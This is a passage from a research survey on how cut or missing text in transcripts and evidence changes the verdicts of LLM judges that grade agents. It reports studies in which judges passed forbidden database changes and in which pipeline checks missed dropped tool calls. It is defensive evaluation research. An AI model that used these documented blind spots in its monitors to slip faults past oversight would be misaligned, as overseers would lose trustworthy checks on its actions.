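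For the second grading, Im removed the limits of 600 characters per tool result and 12,000 per transcript, and kept the model, temperature and prompts the same. The full transcripts had a median length of 11,797 characters, and 57 of the 120 were longer than 12,000. Probably well over 57 had lost text, because a transcript under 12,000 characters could still contain a tool result over 600.

| Measure | Judge (shortened → full) | Policy-aware judge (shortened → full) |
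|---|---|---|
| Agreement with humans: request handled correctly | 58.4% → 60.4% | 62.2% → 61.5% |
| Agreement with humans: policy followed | 67.2% → 68.0% | 67.1% → 67.1% |
| Agreement with humans: right decision on database changes | 57.5% → 58.1% | 60.0% → 59.8% |
| Wrong database decisions that the judge failed, out of 53 | 8 → 6 | 9 → 7 |
| Forbidden database changes that the judge passed, out of 11 | 11 → 10 | 11 → 11 |
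| Verdicts that flipped from fail to pass | 5 | 4 |
| Verdicts that flipped from pass to fail | 3 | 1 |

The agreement figures are weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations in the study. None of the changes in agreement was statistically significant. The largest, a gain of 2 points, had a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +6.3, so the sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the full text.

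The three verdicts that flipped from pass to fail are the candidates for false positives caused by truncation. Im's other counts imply that this judge passed between 99 and 111 of the shortened conversations, so about 3% of its passes became fails when it read the full text.

Some of these flips may be noise. When given the same input twice, the judge gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of conversations, which would mean about two disagreements in 120. This estimate is rough because each final verdict combined two calls, and Im chose the 120 conversations partly by how the evaluators had disagreed about them. Im did not grade the shortened text a second time, so there is no direct count of how many verdicts would have changed without the missing text.

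Given the full text, the judge caught only one of the 11 forbidden database changes, the most serious failures in the sample, so something other than the missing text must explain why it passed the other 10. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11 when it read the full text without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators had judged fully correct.

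This was a mild test of truncation because more than half of the transcripts were already under the 12,000-character limit. Re-judging all 120 conversations with both versions of GPT-4.1 mini cost $0.64.

Verdicts changed more often in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, which tests twelve models on questions about Indian financial regulation. A small judge, phi4-mini, read each question with a reference answer and the model's answer, and returned "correct" or "incorrect". The script cut questions at 600 characters, reference answers at 300 and model answers at 500, which the benchmark had not disclosed. The judge then graded the 449 affected answers again without these limits.

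Of those 449 verdicts, 52 (11.6%) flipped: 33 (7.3%) from correct to incorrect and 19 (4.2%) from incorrect to correct. If a "correct" verdict counts as a positive, the 33 are likely false positives and the 19 are likely missed positives. At least 19 of the original verdicts were negatives, so at most 430 were positives, and at least 7.7% of those positives flipped when the judges saw the full text.

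Truncating the reference answer can cause a false positive as easily as truncating the model's answer. Suppose the judge sees only the first 300 characters of a reference that gives a general deadline, and the missing text contains an exception that applies to the case in question. A model that gives the general deadline is wrong, but its answer matches the part of the reference that the judge sees.

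The new verdicts may also be wrong. A human reviewer agreed with phi4-mini on 43.1% of the 174 answers where it and another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, disagreed. The revised script also set the size of the judge's context window differently, so the caps were not the only change. Random variation should matter less than in Im's experiment, because phi4-mini ran at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable.

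The same benchmark's evaluation scripts had separately cut off some of the models' answers when saving them, and re-judging couldn't restore the missing text. Of 4,128 saved answers, 554 (13.4%) ended exactly at the logging limit. The share was 31.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose answers had a 200-character limit, and 0.3% for LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, whose logs had since been repaired. Comparisons between these models therefore partly reflect differences in their logging settings.

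The benchmark's main result held on the 190 questions where no model's answer had reached its limit. DeepSeek-R1-Distill still came last when code matched answers against the reference text, and still tied for first when answers the judge accepted also counted as correct. But this is weak evidence about whether any particular one of the 554 cut answers received the right verdict.

Cuts also don't necessarily lower a model's score. Gemini 2.5 Flash had originally lost the most text, yet it scored 3.7 points lower under text matching in a later run that saved complete answers. The output limit and the route to the model had changed as well, so the drop has several possible causes.

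### Withholding nearly all the evidence

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested a judge that reads only a customer's request and the agent's final reply. The agent worked at a simulated support desk and was scripted to always follow the procedure. A program made faulty copies of the agent's runs by changing one step in each, for example by skipping the eligibility check before a refund. Since the original runs are correct by construction, any fault a judge reports in them is a false positive.

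A 14-billion-parameter judge given only the request and reply reported a fault in 33 of 100 clean runs. When the same model was given every step and instructed to check each one, it reported none. The true rate may not be zero, since the 95% confidence interval for 100 runs extends to 3.6%.

All 33 false positives came from two groups of runs. The judge flagged 23 of the 34 runs that ended in a valid refund and 10 of the 16 in which the order had already been refunded, but none of the other 50. A likely reason is that when a reply announces a refund, the judge can't tell from the reply alone whether the agent was allowed to give one.

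The reply-only judge also looked much better at finding real faults than it was. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, and the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind. But it flagged the clean originals just as often, because its prompt was the same for both. Its flags on the faulty runs counted as true positives even though it had seen no evidence of the faults.

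The instructions to the two judges also differed, so Mohammadi ran a second experiment that varied the text and the instructions separately. A judge told to check every step, but given only the request and reply, flagged 22 of 141 clean runs. With the same instruction and the steps restored, it again flagged none of the original 100. The missing steps therefore explain the false positives better than the wording of the instructions does.

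The second experiment also revealed a source of error in re-judging old transcripts. On a newer version of Ollama, the reply-only judge flagged 23 of the original 100 clean runs instead of 33, although it read the same text. An evaluator who updated the software between two gradings could have mistaken this drop for an effect of restoring the missing text.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran a similar comparison on written claims, changing only whether the judge's prompt included the source the text was supposed to be based on. In the FRANK dataset, the judge looked for errors in sentences from news summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 80% of the 312 correct sentences when it didn't have the news article, and 31% when it did.

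On a second dataset, LLM-AggreFact, the judge decided whether documents supported 1,100 claims. It wrongly rejected 43% of the supported claims when given only the claim, and 15% when also given the document. This is the stronger of the two results because Kumar and colleagues could score the verdicts directly against the dataset's labels. On FRANK, they had to use another model to match the problems the judge reported to the sentences.

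A more expensive judge did not make up for the missing document. Kumar and colleagues compared three models whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so random guessing scores 50%. The three models scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it.

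Missing evidence can also make a bad answer look good. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not say. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also received the passages, it identified a price range per square foot in one of them. If the property being judged is "acceptable answer", the earlier verdicts were false positives.

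Both studies show how badly a judge can do without evidence, but neither gives a rate that applies to truncated transcripts. A length cap usually leaves a judge with much more than the final reply, and Kumar and colleagues mostly tested claims and answers far shorter than an agent's record.

### Comparing prompts that fit with prompts that don't

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) reports results for prompts that did and did not fit a judge's context window. The judges had to predict which of two pieces of AI-written code a developer had preferred. Six of them had short windows of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, so longer prompts had to be truncated. The table gives each judge's accuracy on the prompts that fitted and then on the truncated ones.

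| Judge | Code completion (fitted → cut) | Chat (fitted → cut) | Code edits (fitted → cut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atla Selene 1 Mini | 42.2% → 19.0% | 29.7% → 16.3% | 36.2% → 25.7% |
| Atla Selene 1 | 47.3% → 18.2% | 33.3% → 22.1% | 36.6% → 34.6% |
| Prometheus 2 | 33.5% → 21.3% | 37.0% → 24.0% | 28.3% → 23.8% |
| Skywork Critic | 49.4% → 31.8% | 52.1% → 51.1% | 33.8% → 25.2% |
| PairRM | 53.8% → 48.5% | 52.6% → 50.7% | 50.0% → 45.8% |
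| GRM-Gemma-2B | 54.6% → 100.0% | 46.2% → 53.8% | 47.2% → 42.9% |

Many of these scores are below 50%, even though the judge had only two options, because some judges changed their choice when the two pieces of code swapped places.

Accuracy was lower on the truncated prompts in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Truncation may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups contain different prompts, and the long ones may be harder to judge even in full. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would need to give a judge the same long prompts both in full and truncated.

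The size of the drop also varied a lot between judges with the same limit. Atla Selene 1 and Skywork Critic are both based on 70-billion-parameter Llama models and have 4,096-token windows, so they should have had to shorten roughly the same prompts. In chat, accuracy was 11.2 points lower on cut prompts for Atla Selene 1 and 1.0 point lower for Skywork Critic. For code edits, it was 2.1 points lower for Atla Selene 1 and 8.6 points lower for Skywork Critic.

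Mittal and colleagues kept only the truncated code completions where the developer had chosen the second option, so a judge that always picked the second could score 100% without reading either. GRM-Gemma-2B's perfect score on these completions therefore doesn't show that truncation helped.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranked 21 judges by how well they found a flaw planted in one of two conversations. The ranking remained stable under "partial observability", which here means that each judge can grade a different subset of the conversation pairs. This isn't evidence that truncation is harmless, because the term doesn't refer to judges reading only part of a conversation.

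### Why averages can hide reversals

A judge's accuracy can stay the same even when many of its verdicts change, because flips that correct errors offset flips that introduce them. If *a* flips correct an error and *b* flips introduce one among *n* verdicts, accuracy changes by (*a* − *b*)/*n*, while the share of verdicts that changed is (*a* + *b*)/*n*. With ten flips each way in 100 verdicts, a fifth of the verdicts change but accuracy does not.

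Changed verdicts can also partly cancel out in the share of positives. In Im's experiment, 8 of the judge's 120 verdicts changed (6.7%), but five changed to "pass" and three to "fail", so the number of passes rose by only two (1.7 percentage points). An evaluator estimating how often the agent succeeded could reasonably ignore that difference, but the individual changes would matter to one who planned to publish any of the three conversations that flipped to "fail" as an example of success.

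Including transcripts that lost no text makes the average change even smaller. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, re-judging removed a net 14 "correct" verdicts, which is 3.1% of the 449 answers whose text had been cut but only 0.3% of the 4,128 answers the judge graded.

A judge's overall accuracy can also rise while it gets worse at its most important task, catching faulty runs. Mohammadi let a language model control the support agent for 60 runs and used a program to label each run clean or faulty. The reply-only judge flagged 18 of the 47 runs labeled clean and 11 of the 13 labeled faulty. When the judge saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged only 4 of the 47 clean runs, but also only 6 of the 13 faulty ones.

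The judge agreed with the program on 49 runs, up from 40, but caught five fewer faults. The program couldn't detect two kinds of fault, so a few of the judge's apparent false positives may have been real faults. Even so, anyone who looked only at the overall agreement figure wouldn't see that the judge missed more faults.

### Why restored text pushes verdicts in different directions

With more text, the judges in Im's experiment passed slightly more conversations, and the judges in the Mohammadi and Kumar studies reported fewer faults in good work, but the judge of Indian financial answers became stricter.

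One likely reason is that the judges default to different verdicts when they find nothing relevant. The financial judge was told to answer "incorrect" only if the answer contained a wrong fact or contradicted the reference. It can't find a contradiction with text it wasn't given, so missing text favours "correct". A judge that looks for unsupported claims has the opposite bias, because almost any claim can seem unsupported if its source is missing.

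The same cut can lead to opposite verdicts under different rubrics. If truncation removes the tool result that shows an order's status, a judge asked to report any sign that the agent broke the rules may find none and clear the agent. But a judge asked to confirm that the agent met every condition may report a violation, as Im's verifier did when it couldn't find an order's pending status.

Giving a judge more text doesn't always reduce false positives. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to check answers to factual questions. When it was given only the answers, it flagged 20% of the correct ones. Adding the question raised this to 54%, and adding the supporting facts as well lowered it to 15%. They suggest that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and mark down anything different, although the wording of the prompt also changed.

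Irrelevant or incomplete evidence can be worse than none. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a source that belonged to a different question, false positives per error-free answer rose to 20.9, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. On the news summaries, adding a correct human-written summary raised the share of good sentences that the judge flagged from 31% to 70%, though it still had the full article.

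Their explanation for the summaries is that no summary covers everything, so the judge treated facts missing from the human version as errors. Similarly, a judge that sees half of a policy and takes it for the whole may treat anything that half doesn't permit as forbidden. So restoring part of the missing text won't necessarily remove a proportional share of the false positives.

The judge must also be able to use the text it is given. In Mohammadi's experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model that read every step still reported faults in all 100 clean runs. Kumar and colleagues found that providing source documents raised balanced accuracy on summaries of long documents only from 68.9% to 70.0%.

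Task difficulty may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about whether the evidence or the model matters more. In the Kumar study, the evidence made a large difference and the choice of model made very little. In Im's, neither the full transcript nor the policy helped GPT-4.1 mini much, but a stronger model caught more of the forbidden changes. All three models in the Kumar study could check a claim against a document, but applying a long policy to a series of database changes was apparently too hard for GPT-4.1 mini, even when it had all the evidence.

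### When a cut is harmless

Truncation is harmless if it keeps everything the verdict depends on, which can be a very small part of the text. Kumar and colleagues tested this on answers written from retrieved passages. For each claim in an answer, they gave the judge only the three most closely related sentences, which made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it read the whole source.

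When Kumar and colleagues kept only the closely related sentences from the source, false positives rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, enough to miss the target they had set in advance. When they instead removed those sentences and kept the rest, false positives nearly tripled, although the judge still had most of the source.

Which text a cut removes matters more than how much it removes. Leaving irrelevant text in did little damage. When Kumar and colleagues mixed the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors the judge caught fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

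Choosing sentences by how closely they relate to a claim may work less well on transcripts than on factual documents, where the sentence that settles a claim usually mentions the same things as the claim. In a transcript, the decisive passage may be a customer's "yes, go ahead", which shares no words with a claim that the agent charged a fee without permission.

An unchanged verdict after re-judging does not show that the cut was harmless. Most of Im's verdicts stayed the same, including ten passes for conversations with forbidden database changes. Those ten verdicts were wrong with both the shortened text and the full text.

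Mohammadi's reply-only judge correctly cleared 67 of the 100 clean runs without seeing any of the agent's steps, so a correct verdict doesn't prove that a judge saw them.

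## Signals that show text was missing

A judge can give a correct or unchanged verdict without having read the decisive passage, so an evaluator needs other signs that text was missing. Some signals show that text was cut, but few show whether the missing text mattered.

### The judge's confidence

A judge might be less confident in its verdict when evidence is missing. If so, an evaluator could pass low-confidence verdicts to a person. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested this on Laya, a model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Laya is a small classifier, not a generative judge, and returns only a probability for each option. By default it reads at most 512 tokens, including the question and options, and drops the end of any text that doesn't fit.

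Khan and T tested Laya on documents in which they knew the position of the decisive passage. They took 177 short texts, each with a known answer to one of five questions, such as whether a message was positive or which hardware fault it described. They placed each text at ten positions, from the first token to token 1,500, in 1,800 tokens of unrelated office notices. They ran three versions of Laya on these documents, with windows of 512, 768, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. The versions were the released model, one with extra training on short texts, and one with extra training that included texts buried in filler. Including several side experiments, they made 93,275 requests.

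When the window left out the evidence, the released version of Laya answered 26.4% of questions correctly. Guessing would have scored 27.0%, and always giving each question's most common answer would have scored 35.6%. Laya's mean confidence (the probability it gave to its chosen option) was 0.57 whether or not the window included the evidence.

The study also reports AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen request with missing evidence has lower confidence than a randomly chosen request with visible evidence. A perfect signal would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5.

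| Version of Laya | Accuracy (evidence read → cut) | Mean confidence (read → cut) | AUROC | Cut requests with confidence of at least 0.9 | Wrong answers among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 38.5% → 26.4% | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.50 | 17.3% | 70.6% |
| Trained on short texts | 40.8% → 27.2% | 0.74 → 0.67 | 0.53 | 51.3% | 61.5% |
| Trained on long texts | 68.4% → 27.2% | 0.87 → 0.82 | 0.55 | 59.3% | 65.2% |

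The released version is a weak test of the idea because it made little use of the evidence even when the input included it. The version trained on long texts is a better test. Its accuracy fell by 41 points when the evidence was missing, but its confidence barely changed.

The AUROC of 0.55 for confidence also averages over opposite patterns. On hardware faults the AUROC was 0.77, so confidence tended to fall when the evidence was missing. On sentiment it was 0.24, so the model was usually more confident without the evidence. A confidence threshold that works for one question could therefore do harm on another.

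Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, the version trained on long texts was wrong 18.2% of the time when the evidence was visible and 65.2% of the time when it was missing. An evaluator who tested this acceptance threshold on short documents would see only the lower error rate.

Laya's probabilities, like a generative judge's stated confidence, are based only on the text it receives. Laya's numbers may not apply to generative judges, though, because the documents were artificial, another language model wrote the labels, and a generative judge can at least output "can't tell".

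Some evidence suggests that generative models are overconfident in a similar situation. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna chose which of several legal holdings fitted a case and stated its confidence. When none of the options was correct, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91% in those picks. Rejecting answers with confidence below 90% removed many of these errors, but finding a threshold that works takes labelled data. The parallel to truncation is loose because the pilot removed the right answer, not the evidence.

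### Self-agreement and agreement between judges

Grading every transcript twice, another common check, doesn't reveal missing text, because the same passage is missing each time. High self-agreement shows only that chance has little influence on the verdicts. Im's judge had a self-agreement of 98.2% but matched the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. The verifier that rejected a valid order change five times was wrong for the same reason each time. Taking a majority vote over many gradings doesn't help either, because it can't remove an error that every grading shares.

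A model can become more consistent when evidence is missing, because it falls back on a default answer. When Khan and T gave Laya documents with no evidence in them, the released version gave the same sentiment answer for 90.7% of the documents, and the version trained on short texts did so for all of them.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard than agreement. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the property being judged, and change it when a small edit does. Grading the same text twice doesn't test for either.

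Agreement between judges may be more useful, because different models are likely to fall back on different defaults. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three LLMs graded essays from the Thai bar exam. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 with all the materials. It fell to 0.57 without the grading regulation and to 0.47 without the model answer.

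But human examiners who had all the materials reached only 0.36. An evaluator who saw only the score of 0.47 would have had no reason to suspect that the judges were missing materials. Low agreement suggests missing text only if the evaluator knows how well the same judges agree on complete inputs.

### Asking the judge whether something is missing

Asking the judge whether its transcript is complete may not work, because language models tend to be bad at noticing omissions, even when they have the full text to compare against. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note about it. Some notes had a fact removed, and others had one added or altered. Across eight judge designs, the judges scored the flawed note below the intact version in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact was added or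 altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one was removed (chance would give 50%).

The judge did better when it listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. With the best single prompt of this kind, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. This is harder with a truncated transcript, because the judge has no complete version from which to make the list. An evaluator could still list the items a verdict needs, such as the identity check and the final tool result, and ask whether the transcript includes each one. None of the studies covered here tested this on truncated transcripts.

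Marking a gap helps models identify missing text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 69.6% on a measure that penalises both missed lines and wrongly named ones. In a follow-up with three of the models, adding a placeholder at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason to leave a visible marker such as "[trimmed]", although the marker doesn't show whether the missing text mattered.

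### Truncation flags

Some software records a truncation flag whenever it shortens a text. To assess the flag, an evaluator needs to measure both its recall (the share of harmful cuts that are flagged) and its precision (the share of flagged cuts that are harmful).

Laya's software has such a flag. In the study's main experiment, the evidence fell outside the window in 1,770 requests, and the flag marked all of them, for a recall of 100%. That recall was guaranteed, because evidence can't go missing from a text that nobody shortened. But the flag marked 5,310 requests in total, so its precision was only 33.3%. In nearly all the other flagged requests, the evidence was still fully visible.

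The 33.3% figure comes from the positions Khan and T chose. Every document was too long for the three smaller windows, so the flag marked all of them. Of the ten positions, five lay beyond the 512-token window, three beyond the 768-token window and two beyond the 1,024-token window. Precision was therefore 50%, 30% and 20%, or 10 out of 30 overall.

An invented example shows how much precision can vary. An evaluator has 1,000 customer service transcripts, and the judge reads only the first 12,000 characters of each. Four hundred transcripts are 20,000 characters long, and the rest fit within that limit. The flag marks the same 400 transcripts whatever the judge has to decide.

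| Question for the judge | Where the decisive passage usually is | Flagged transcripts that lost it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent check the customer's identity? | near the start | 20 of 400 | 5% | 100% |
| Did the agent quote the right price? | anywhere, with equal probability | 160 of 400 | 40% | 100% |
| Did the agent solve the problem in the end? | near the end | 360 of 400 | 90% | 100% |

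The 40% in the middle row is the share of each long transcript that the judge doesn't read. Throwing out every flagged transcript would make sense for the last question, but for the identity check it would discard 380 usable verdicts to avoid 20 bad ones. If the judge read the end of each transcript instead of the beginning, the pattern would reverse.

Precision also depends on which error the evaluator wants to catch. Suppose the judge reports that the agent never warned the customer about a fee. Any missing message could contain the warning, so all 400 flags would correctly identify unsupported positives, even if most of those verdicts were true.

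A truncation flag catches every cut made by the software that sets it, but it can miss cuts made elsewhere. The revised judge script in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* checks that every prompt fits the context window, and all 4,128 prompts passed. However, the logging code had already truncated hundreds of the answers in those prompts, which the script could not detect.

A length exactly equal to a known limit is a useful sign of truncation, even if no complete copy survives. A few complete texts will have that length by chance, but hundreds won't. The signal fails when software drops whole messages, because the remaining text can then be any length.

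*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that counts how often each limit takes effect. In a comparison of eight models, its 200,000-character limit shortened an answer in 164 of 33,656 judge prompts (0.5%). Truncation this rare is unlikely to have affected the overall ranking much, but the count doesn't show whether any of the 164 verdicts was wrong.

The count also doesn't show which answer lost text. Each prompt contained one answer from the model under test and one from a baseline model. Four of the eight models had exactly 11 cuts each, and two of those four could write at most 4,096 tokens, far too few to reach the limit. So the overlong answers in those comparisons were probably the baseline's.

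### What happens when a model reads a flagged text again

Khan and T recommend rereading a flagged text with a larger window, or with a different cutting rule, instead of rejecting it. How much this helps depends on how well the model handles the extra text. Increasing the window from 512 to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy by 21.6 points for the version of Laya trained on long texts, but by 6.2 points for the released version.

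The likely reason is that irrelevant text lowers the released version's accuracy even when nothing is missing. It answered 79% of questions correctly from the evidence alone, 61% with 100 tokens of office notices added, and 52% with 800. With 800 tokens of text from Laya's other tasks, which looked more like evidence, accuracy fell to 42%. Training on long texts kept accuracy at 76% with the office notices, but it was still only 44% with text from the other tasks.

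Khan and T also compared several ways of fitting a long document into 512 tokens, using 1,120 documents of 1,000 or 1,800 tokens with the evidence at seven different positions. They didn't run this comparison on the version trained on long texts.

| What the model reads | Released | Trained on short texts |
|---|---|---|
| The beginning only (the default) | 28% | 33% |
| The end only | 32% | 33% |
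| A quarter from the beginning, the rest from the end | 33% | 39% |
| Half from each end | 34% | 39% |
| Sentences that share words with the question or options | 32% | 41% |
| The whole document in overlapping windows | 40% | 46% |
| As much as fits in a 2,048-token window | 33% | 39% |

The overlapping-window method, or window scan, has the model read 312 tokens at a time and keeps the answer from the window where the model is most confident. It beat the 2,048-token window even though both covered the whole document. Khan and T think the shorter windows helped because each contained less irrelevant text. The method takes 6 to 11 passes over a document, and it relies on the same confidence scores that did not reveal missing evidence, so it may not suit other models.

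Khan and T also ran an experiment that resembles a conversation in which a later message contradicts an earlier one. They put two texts with opposite sentiment in one document, 900 tokens apart. When the released version received both texts, it followed the earlier one in 71% of cases and the later one in 28%. With the default window, which removed the later text, it followed the earlier one in 84%.

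### Comparing the judge's input with the source

An evaluator can also compare the judge's input with the stored transcript. Comparing only their total lengths can miss truncation, because the prompt also contains other text. If a script cuts a 20,000-character transcript to 12,000 characters and adds a 9,000-character rubric, the prompt is 21,000 characters long, which is longer than the original transcript.

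Comparing message by message avoids this problem. The check searches the prompt for the full text of each stored message and lists any text it can't find. For the order change that Im's verifier rejected, it would have listed the missing end of the tool result, including the order status. Unlike a flag, which would have shown only that the software removed something, this check produces the missing text, so a person or program can search it for the decisive passage.

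The comparison has to use the final version of the prompt, but the server may still shorten the prompt after that. Token counts can help detect this, so Lushtaku and colleagues record how many prompt tokens each request used, where the service reports it. If the count is the same for every long transcript, the server is probably cutting them all at its limit.

### An evaluation that lost its tool calls

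A comparison of the judge's input with the source record can pass even when text is missing, if it leaves out part of the record. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied an evaluation in which judges decided whether individual steps in an agent's run were wrong. A renderer program turned each run into a text file for the judge, copying the text of every message but not the tool calls, which were stored in a separate field. Agents often call a tool without writing anything, so 53 of the 60 judged steps were blank. The judges were missing decisive text, just as they would be after truncation, although no length limit was involved.

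Every file matched its hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, because the renderer had left out the tool calls before the hashes were computed. A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed, so it can't reveal that the file was already incomplete. Comparing the length of each message's text would also have missed the problem, since the blank messages had no text to begin with.

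Xia and colleagues restored the tool calls and had five judges grade both versions. Each of the 30 runs had one step that the benchmark labelled wrong and one it labelled correct. The judges read either the run up to the step being graded or the whole run. A step counted as flagged only if the judge called it wrong in two separate gradings. Each cell in the table gives the number of steps flagged out of 30, before and after restoration.

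| Judge | Wrong steps, run up to the step | Wrong steps, whole run | Correct steps, run up to the step | Correct steps, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 → 20 | 17 → 22 | 0 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 → 19 | 13 → 18 | 15 → 9 | 6 → 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 → 20 | 12 → 21 | 23 → 7 | 8 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 → 21 | 9 → 15 | 7 → 9 | 4 → 3 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 → 19 | 18 → 16 | 17 → 7 | 15 → 4 |

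A false positive here is an error flag on a correct step. Across the five judges, restoring the tool calls lowered false positives from 62 to 34 out of 150 when the judges read up to the step, and from 35 to 17 when they read the whole run. They also found more of the real errors. The prompts and settings differed between judges, so the differences between rows don't come only from the models.

The judges' responses didn't identify what was missing. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 20 of the 26 blank steps that were wrong and 22 of the 27 that were correct, so its flags gave almost no information about whether the agent had acted correctly. They also gave no sign that anything was wrong with the input.

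Claude Opus 5's abstentions were a better signal of missing text. The judges could answer "cannot decide", and when Claude Opus 5 read the run only up to the step being judged, it gave this answer at least once for each of the 53 blank steps. It never did so for the same steps after the missing text was restored. But the evaluation hid this signal by counting the abstentions as "no error". When Claude Opus 5 read the whole run, it flagged 14 of the blank steps, although their tool calls were still missing. The answer format had no option for reporting a defective input, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judges could have described the problem if asked.

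The omission also distorted the evaluation's main result, on whether later events help a judge recognise an error. With the original files, Claude Opus 5 flagged wrong steps 15 more times and correct steps 2 more times when it read the whole run, a difference of 13. With the tool calls restored, the difference was 2, so most of the apparent benefit of hindsight had come from the missing calls.

Disagreement between the judges would have been a clue. When they read up to the step, they flagged between 2 and 22 of the wrong steps, depending on the judge, before the missing text was restored, and between 19 and 21 afterwards. Similar totals don't prove that the judges flagged the same steps, but the pattern fits the drop in agreement when the Thai exam graders lacked materials.

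Xia and colleagues also tested two programs that checked the records and the judges' files. Both had passed the real files. The researchers then deliberately introduced 34 faults that both programs should have been able to catch. One, a tool result with no matching tool call, got past both. The programs checked that every call had a result, but not that every result had a call. One program also compared a text's hash with a second hash of the same text, so that check could never fail.

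The pipeline also kept running after checks failed. In one test, the program that built the files reported an error, but the defective file still reached a stand-in for the judge, which only recorded what it received.

Xia and colleagues then added three safeguards and tested them on 19 faults. Stopping after any failed step caught 11. Checking the files again just before use caught another four, and requiring a call for every tool result caught three more. The last fault was a leftover script that never ran. These results may be optimistic, because they developed the safeguards on the same 30 runs and knew the code when they wrote the faults. They also chose this pipeline after discovering its omission, so it can't be used to estimate how common such omissions are.

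An evaluator can test the renderer with a message whose only content is a tool call, to see whether the call reaches the judge's input. A similar test can detect truncation. The test transcript should be as long as the longest real one, with a different unique sentence at the start, in the middle, at the end and at the end of a long tool result. If the evaluator replaces the judge with a program that records its input, the recording will show which of the four sentences arrive, without any calls to a judge.

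## Testing whether a positive depends on the omitted text

An evaluator who knows which transcripts lost text can grade them again to find out which verdicts depended on it. This needs controls, because a judge can also change its verdict by chance or because its input got longer. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Select the positives whose transcripts lost text, and a random sample of the negatives.
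2. Check whether the judge's quotations appear in the text it received.
3. Re-judge each transcript in full, with the model, prompt and settings unchanged.
4. Re-judge the same shortened text, to count the flips that happen by chance.
5. Re-judge the shortened text with neutral text in place of the missing part, to separate the effect of length from the effect of content.
6. Where a verdict flips, restore the missing text in steps to find the passage responsible.
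7. Have people read the flips and a sample of the other transcripts.

For 80 positives and 80 negatives, steps 3 to 5 take 480 verdicts. These would cost about $14 at the rate Im paid for GPT-5.6 Sol verdicts on full transcripts, which was $6.96 for 240. Most of the effort goes into human reading.

### Selecting the transcripts

The evaluator can find the transcripts that lost text by comparing each stored message with the judge's final prompt. If there are too many to re-judge, the evaluator should take a random sample. Picking the positives that look doubtful would find more verdicts that flip, but the flip rate could not then be used to estimate the rate for the rest.

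The evaluator can't run this test on a transcript if the logging code discarded the missing text or if the full transcript exceeds the judge's context window. In the second case, switching to a model with a larger window would change both the judge and the text, so a different verdict could come from either. The evaluator should report how many positives fall into each group, since it remains unknown whether they depend on the omitted text.

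It also helps to include a few transcripts that were not truncated. Their shortened and full prompts should be identical, character for character. Any difference means the new script changed something besides the length limit.

### Matching the judge's quotations

If the judge supports its verdict with quotations, a program can search for each one in the text the judge received, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. When a quotation appears nowhere in the full transcript, the judge has paraphrased or invented it. When it appears only in the supposedly omitted part, the evaluator's record of the judge's input is probably wrong.

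A match proves that the quoted words were in the judge's input. How much this supports the positive depends on the kind of claim.

| Claim | What a matching quotation can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "X occurred" | that X occurred, if the quotation is the proof itself, such as a tool result | whether missing text changes its meaning |
| "X occurred without permission" | that X occurred | whether somebody gave permission |
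| "X never occurred" | nothing, since no quotation can show an absence | the whole claim |
| "It ended in X" | that X was true at that point | whether a later event changed it |
| "Mostly X" | that the quoted messages show X | how many of the other messages do |
| "Drifted towards X" | a difference between early and late messages, if the quotations cover both | when and how the change happened |

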